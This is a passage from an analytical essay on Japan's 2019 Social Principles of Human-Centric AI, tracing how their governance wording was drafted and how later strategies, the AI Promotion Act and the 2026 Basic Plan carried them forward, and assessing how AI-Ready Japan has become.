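The state holds a great deal of data, and BSA asked it to publish the non-confidential part in machine-readable form, free for anyone to use. The secretariat proposed a sentence to this effect but left out "non-confidential". Kitano objected that the sentence then covered all government data, a problem BSA's wording would have avoided. Nakagawa also thought it went too far. The members agreed to look for milder wording, but the final text contains no commitment to open data. This omission fits poorly with footnote 5, which describes all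 information as ready for use in AI.

Most of what matters about a set of data is how old the data are when the system uses them, who outside the organisation can work with them, and what the people they describe have received in return.

### Governance

Under the fifth change, government, companies, universities and the public should keep revising the aims of the other four as society and technology change. Together they should identify problems, assess effects and decide on rules, standards and codes of conduct, and they should be able to put their decisions into practice.

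Hiroshi Maruyama asked in November for "agile" governance because the technology moves fast. Sudoh praised the idea, but by December the word was gone. Hori explained that he had written that governance should act nimbly and across ministries, and that Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo had replaced this with wording that ordinary readers would find easier. Sudoh complained that the Japanese government used the word "agile" without doing anything about it, but he agreed to restore the word. It never returned to the Japanese text, though the unofficial English translation of the draft contains the phrase "agile system".

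Losing the word does little harm, because the final text still includes constant revision and flexible methods. Dropping "across ministries" and never restoring it does more harm, because a system for hospitals may need the consent of several ministries. The November outline also required the government itself to be AI-Ready. Nitta wanted to make this clearer in December, but the final text leaves the requirement out, so a ministry can tell others to change while it still works on paper.

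The wording on people who are seldom heard went through three versions. The draft referred to "diverse stakeholders" and, separately, to people who find it hard to speak up. JEITA pointed out that the second group are stakeholders too. The secretariat then contrasted them with "people who speak actively", which several members disliked. Niori and Nakagawa settled on diverse stakeholders "including" those who find it hard to speak up. The official English version separates the two groups again. The difference matters if it determines who helps make the rules and who is only surveyed.

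Governance should not rely on law alone. In December, an economy ministry official had asked for a mention of rules that companies voluntarily build into their technology. For example, a navigation app could be built never to route lorries past a school at home time. Such rules are quicker to introduce than legislation, but a company can drop them just as quickly, so they are a poor substitute for law where a mistake could ruin someone's life. BSA and the software company Salesforce suggested an independent advisory body, with public and private members, to help write and revise principles of this kind. The secretariat noted the idea for future policy.

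BSA also thought it was too prescriptive to say that people "must" be able to get an appropriate explanation of an AI system. It wanted someone to assess first what level of explanation was appropriate. The members kept "must" and added that the explanation should suit the use as well as the situation. This was a fair answer, because a film recommendation and a refused loan call for different explanations, and a person refused a loan should not have to wait for an assessment to learn whether they are owed an explanation.

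Finally, countries should align their rules and work together on problems that cross borders. Intel, BSA, JEITA and JILIS had pressed for a more international outlook, and the members kept the phrase "international cooperation system" when the secretariat proposed vaguer wording.

A reader can check governance by asking when a system's rules last changed and who has requested changes. If only the supplier or the ministry has, people who are seldom heard have probably had no say.

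### One gap is enough

In an invented example, a regional hospital has one radiologist, who comes in two days a week, and patients wait up to five days for chest scan results. The hospital wants AI to read the scans on the other days so that patients with urgent findings hear at once. It would need a different plan if its purpose were to save the radiologist's salary.

Suppose that four of the five changes are in place.

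If the gap is in social systems, the AI cannot send its results to the hospital's patient records. Nurses copy them by hand and fall behind, and the hospital gives up after a month. If it is in industry, the start-up that adapted the software for small hospitals runs out of money, and the only other supplier wants a ten-year contract that the hospital cannot afford. If it is in innovation, the hospital cannot test the AI on its own patients, because their old scans are on film and nobody has worked out how to use them without exposing private details. The doctors therefore refuse to rely on the AI. If it is in governance, no one has settled who is responsible for a missed tumour, and the hospital's lawyer advises against starting.

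If the gap is in people, the hospital does start using the AI. The records connect, the supplier is sound, the old scans are available and the rules are clear. But none of the staff know that the AI was trained mostly on scans of patients in their forties, so no one thinks to test it on the hospital's own patients, who are mostly over seventy. The doctors take "no finding" to mean nothing is there. After the system misses three tumours, the hospital switches it off.

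All five changes are necessary here, as Intel wanted the text to say. People are still "the key" in one respect. If any of the other four changes is missing, the system cannot start, but if people are unprepared, it can run until patients are harmed.

A hospital that has made all five changes might compare the costs and hire a second radiologist instead of using AI. Under footnote 5 it would still be AI-Ready, since it could bring in AI whenever it needed to.

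## How to judge whether Japan has become AI-Ready

A society can be AI-Ready before it uses any AI, so counting AI systems will not show how ready Japan is. The Social Principles contain no targets or dates, so anyone assessing Japan's readiness has to choose them.

The first step is to set a threshold for how many people must know enough about AI to use it. In footnote 5, the threshold is all individuals, which no country can achieve, if only because some of its people are infants. Nine in ten adults would be a usable standard, provided the judge sets it before seeing any results. The judge also needs a way to observe ability. For example, researchers could show a sample of adults an AI system's answer that contains a mistake and count how many find it. The judge should assess each of the five changes separately rather than average them, because all five are necessary.

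### Keidanren's five levels

The nearest thing to a scale came from industry, nine days before the Council's last meeting. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019), published on 19 February, gives separate guidance to companies, individuals, and social systems and industrial platforms. Only companies get levels. The full table from Keidanren is in Japanese and also covers specialists. This is a shortened version:

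| Level | Management | Employees | Systems and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not understand AI | Rely on experience and intuition; contractors run most systems | Collecting and combining data takes years |
| 2 | Sees the potential but has no concrete strategy | A few know the basics of AI | Some data are fit for analysis |
| 3 | Has AI in its strategy and commits money to it | Use AI in everyday work | Workflows are in digital form |
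| 4 | Includes people who understand AI and data | More than half are highly AI-literate | Most business data are available almost in real time |
| 5 | Leads the renewal of the whole industry | All have a grounding in maths, data and AI | Everything is in digital form and in use in real time |

A company can be at different levels in different columns. A retailer whose president gives speeches about AI but whose sales figures take a year to extract is at level 2 in one column and level 1 in another. The lower level is more useful because it shows what is holding the company back.

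Keidanren divides individuals into researchers, engineers and ordinary users, and wants schools to make everyone AI-literate. For institutions, it recommends open public data, rules on personal data, and insurance and investigations for accidents caused by AI. These are lists of actions, and a school or town hall cannot use them to rate itself.

Kitano, who led the work, told the Council that the table had attracted a lot of attention, much of it favourable, but also criticism on social media. The Cabinet Office minutes do not record what the critics objected to. Kitano replied that the table was a tool for motivating managers and that nobody had to use it. He said companies that already understood the point could ignore it and carry on.

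That is a fair defence of a tool meant to motivate companies, but it also means the table cannot measure how ready Japan is as a whole, because the companies that choose to rate themselves are likely to be the most enthusiastic ones. The Chubu Economic Federation (2020), a regional business group, referred its members to the guide but did not require them to use it.

Firms also move up the levels by using AI, so a firm that could adopt it at once but has no need for it would get stuck at level 2, although it would count as ready under footnote 5. Ethics appears in the table as a set of issues to sort out and comply with, so a care company could reach the top level with a scheduling system that penalizes Mrs Sato for sending a stranger away, as long as no rule forbids it.

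### What became of the words

Ministers adopted AI Strategy 2019, the government's first attempt to carry out the vision, that June. The Cabinet Office text lists the three values and commits the government to respecting them, but its summary of them, "a sustainable society that embraces diversity", leaves out dignity. Its four goals cover talent, industry, technology and international networks, and none uses the term "AI-Ready". In the strategy, the government also expects companies to "comply" with the Social Principles, which is odd because the principles are not binding.

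Its education targets, set with 2025 in mind, are the closest the government came to putting numbers on readiness:

| Group | Target per year | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates with basic literacy | About 1 million | Everyone who graduates |
| University and technical-college graduates with beginner's skills | About 500,000 | Everyone who graduates |
| Those able to apply AI in their own field | About 250,000 | All students of science, engineering and medicine, plus 30% of those in the humanities and social sciences |
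| Experts | About 2,000, including 100 at the very top | Loosely, Japan's 6,000 largest companies and 500 industries |
| Working adults offered training | About 1 million | A quarter of the 60 million workforce in ten years, minus 5 million new graduates |

Officials derived most of these numbers from the size of a group and none from a study of how many people with such skills the country needed. The strategy also fell far short of the vision, because even if every adult took up the offer in the last row and every course worked, three quarters of the workforce would still be without training after ten years.

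In April 2024 two ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover how companies should develop, provide and use AI. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of economy ministry slides, Iino (2024) traces the guidelines to the Social Principles. The passage Iino takes from the 2019 text is about AI's large benefits and the care its large effects call for, and it mentions none of the three values. A company would have to read the guidelines themselves to learn how they treat dignity.

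Dignity, diversity and sustainability are harder to find in the preparations for the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill listed four other principles: research capacity and competitiveness, coordination from research to use, transparent and proper methods, and international cooperation. The upper house named the Social Principles in a resolution, but that resolution is not part of the statute.

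The values reappear in the AI Basic Plan, which the Act requires. The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. In the text of the second plan that went to the government's AI headquarters, the Cabinet Office says the reason for balancing innovation with risk is to realise the ideals of the Social Principles. The plan gives dignity the strongest support of the values. It commits the government to a human-centric AI society that respects individual dignity, and it warns against depending on AI so much that people stop thinking. It cites diversity and inclusion as a reason to close gaps in AI use between age groups and regions.

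Sustainability has a narrower meaning in the plan than in the 2019 text, which included climate change under this value. In the plan, "sustainable" mainly describes local public services and the AI industry, and electricity is mostly something that AI needs more of.

The plan aims for "AX" (AI transformation), which means rethinking decisions and ways of working on the assumption that AI is available. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) had already replaced the goal of an AI-Ready society with an "AI-Powered" one, a term the 2019 table had used for its top level. The provisional English translation of the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) has a section called "Building an AI-powered Society", though the Japanese heading means "continuing change towards an AI society".

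The new terms change the goal. The Social Principles leave open whether to use AI, but Keidanren wrote in 2023 that Japan had to move beyond that question.

The 2019 wording of the Social Principles is still the standard for judging whether Japan is AI-Ready, because the government has not yet revised it. In the 2019 comment round, someone asked for a date for developing the principles further, and the secretariat deferred the matter. The second plan still cites the version of 29 March 2019, and under it the government will consider what form the principles should take now that society is being rebuilt around AI. A review is sensible after seven years in which AI went from recognising images to carrying out whole tasks.

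### How a judgement goes wrong

The most common mistake is to count adoption as readiness. An office could have a 100% adoption rate even if everyone pasted AI answers into letters without reading them. The second plan puts the number of government employees involved in the roll-out of Gennai, the state's own generative AI service, at 180,000. This figure measures how widely the state has distributed the tool, but not how often officials use it or whether they notice its errors.

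The number of programmes is also a poor measure of results. The target for working adults was to offer training to a million of them, which a ministry could meet with online courses that nobody finishes. The quality of teaching matters too. Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan aims to produce 250,000 AI experts a year* (2019) reported that the average high-school teacher earned 4.32 million yen a year, while a data scientist could earn up to 12 million. Pay alone would lead few people who could do either job to choose teaching.

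The number of graduates from AI courses doesn't show whether they learned the skills Japan lacks, since even good courses may teach the wrong ones. Kenji Kushida of Stanford University argued in *「AI人材」育成の真価は課題設定能力* (2020) that Japan mostly needed managers and front-line staff who could work out which problem to give to AI. Training people to build the underlying tools would waste money if the country had misjudged which skills it lacked.

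An assessment based on accurate figures can also overlook the values in the Social Principles. The second plan prepares for a bill that would let companies pass on personal data without consent if AI developers used it only for purposes comparable to compiling statistics. The bill would also add fines for companies that broke the conditions. If it leads to more data for AI, an index of data supply will rise. But the Social Principles describe a society in which people provide their data with peace of mind, and a patient who was never asked for consent may not have that peace of mind. A fair assessment would report the amount of data alongside a survey of how the people it describes feel about its use.

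The last mistake is to choose the measures after seeing the results. AI Strategy 2019 suggested labour productivity as a measure of industrial strength. Someone who wanted a more favourable result in 2026 could switch to AI-related investment such as data centres, which the Cabinet Office slides of July 2026 show tripling from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to a projected 1.2 trillion in 2029. Each new slogan makes switching easier, since progress towards "AX" is counted from zero in 2026. Keeping at least one measure from 2019 for each change, even if it now shows poor results, guards against this.

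### Five verdicts

Much of the evidence for 2026 consists of the government's own plans. If officials still plan to build something, it is probably not finished. But they also have a reason to emphasize gaps, because they can use them to justify budgets. Their plans are therefore better evidence of what is unfinished than of how far behind Japan is.

Japan's **people** are not yet ready. In 2019 the government aimed for every school-leaver to have the basics by about 2025, and "Information I", a high-school subject compulsory since 2022, should have brought the youngest adults closest to that goal. But the second plan still lists a minimum of AI literacy as a goal for all citizens. It also includes a study of which skills the economy needs, which would have been more useful before officials set the 2019 targets. The government has made progress on one gap in the Social Principles, the lack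 of help for workers who lose their jobs. It now plans to study which jobs AI replaces and which it supports, and to act on the results.

**Social systems** are not ready either. AJBCC's *Japan looks to* (2018), an article from an Australian-Japanese business committee, reports that before the Social Principles existed, a government AI council identified slow digitisation, low IT investment and a shortage of staff as three obstacles. In its April 2019 slides, the Cabinet Office scheduled a shared data infrastructure for health, medicine and care for 2020. Six years after that date, the second plan lists infrastructure for linking data in medicine, education, farming and construction as work to be done. Some hospitals and towns may be far ahead, but a patient who moves between two hospitals needs both to be ready.

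For **industry**, productivity is the measure with the clearest baseline. In 2017 a Japanese worker produced $47.5 of output an hour, compared with $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France, according to Japan Productivity Center figures in AI Strategy 2019, adjusted for price differences between countries. To catch up in about ten years, Japan's productivity had to grow by just over 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. Closing the gap with the United States would take about 4% a year if American productivity did not grow, and the rest of the 6% allows for growth abroad.

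The July 2026 slides estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could bring an average gain of 1.3% a year. That figure and the strategy's may treat inflation differently, but 1.3% would be a small part of what the strategy required. Productivity also depends on much besides AI, and productivity figures don't show whether the cleaner on a short contract would have any means of support if the job ended.

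Comparisons of AI use also suggest that Japan is not yet AI-Ready. In 2018 slides for the Council, a Keidanren task force described Japan as a lap behind. The second plan acknowledges that the gaps in AI use and private investment between Japan and growing economies widened in the period up to 2025, though it gives no figures. Jiji Press' report on the first plan, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, noted that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in developing AI. In a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the same plan describes AI use in daily life and business as "limited". Low use alone would not prove a lack of readiness, but the government also finds that smaller and regional firms need hands-on help to adopt AI, which a ready firm would not need.

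The second plan reports that AI use in large companies is accelerating quickly and that investment in AI development is growing, including by start-ups. Industry as a whole is therefore not ready, with large firms well ahead of small ones. A better test of the start-up part would be how many founders of failed companies have found a job or new funding a year later.

The **environment for innovation** is partly ready, helped by a change in AI that nobody on the Council planned for. In 2019, getting all information into a form that AI could analyse required years of work on databases, but the AI models of 2026 can read untidy reports and scanned forms. The second plan takes advantage of this by starting with workplace data that nobody has fully structured. The state's own data are less ready. The Council declined to promise open data in 2019, and in 2026 the government was still planning to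 make its data machine-readable. A simple way to check progress over the next few years would be to pick a hundred public datasets at random and count how many an outside researcher can use within a day.

**Governance** has come furthest. In 2019 Japan had a statement of ideals and a temporary panel to write it. By 2026 it had an AI law, a headquarters to coordinate the ministries, an institute that tests the safety of AI models, and official guidance on proper development and use. The government replaced its first AI plan in under seven months and, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal framework. The word "agile", which the Council dropped from its text, returns in the second plan as "responsible agile governance", and the government has now taken some action to support it.

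The public had a month to comment on the Social Principles in 2019. In June 2026 it had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second plan, according to the Japan Association of New Economy (2026) in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*. The association asked for about a month and complained that the government had similarly rushed the guidance on proper use. The association represents businesses, so its complaint is not direct evidence about people who find it hard to speak up. But if a lobby group with its own policy department could not respond properly in a week, a group of elderly volunteers would probably not have managed it either. Japan has the institutions that the fifth change requires, but it does not yet give the public a proper part in them.
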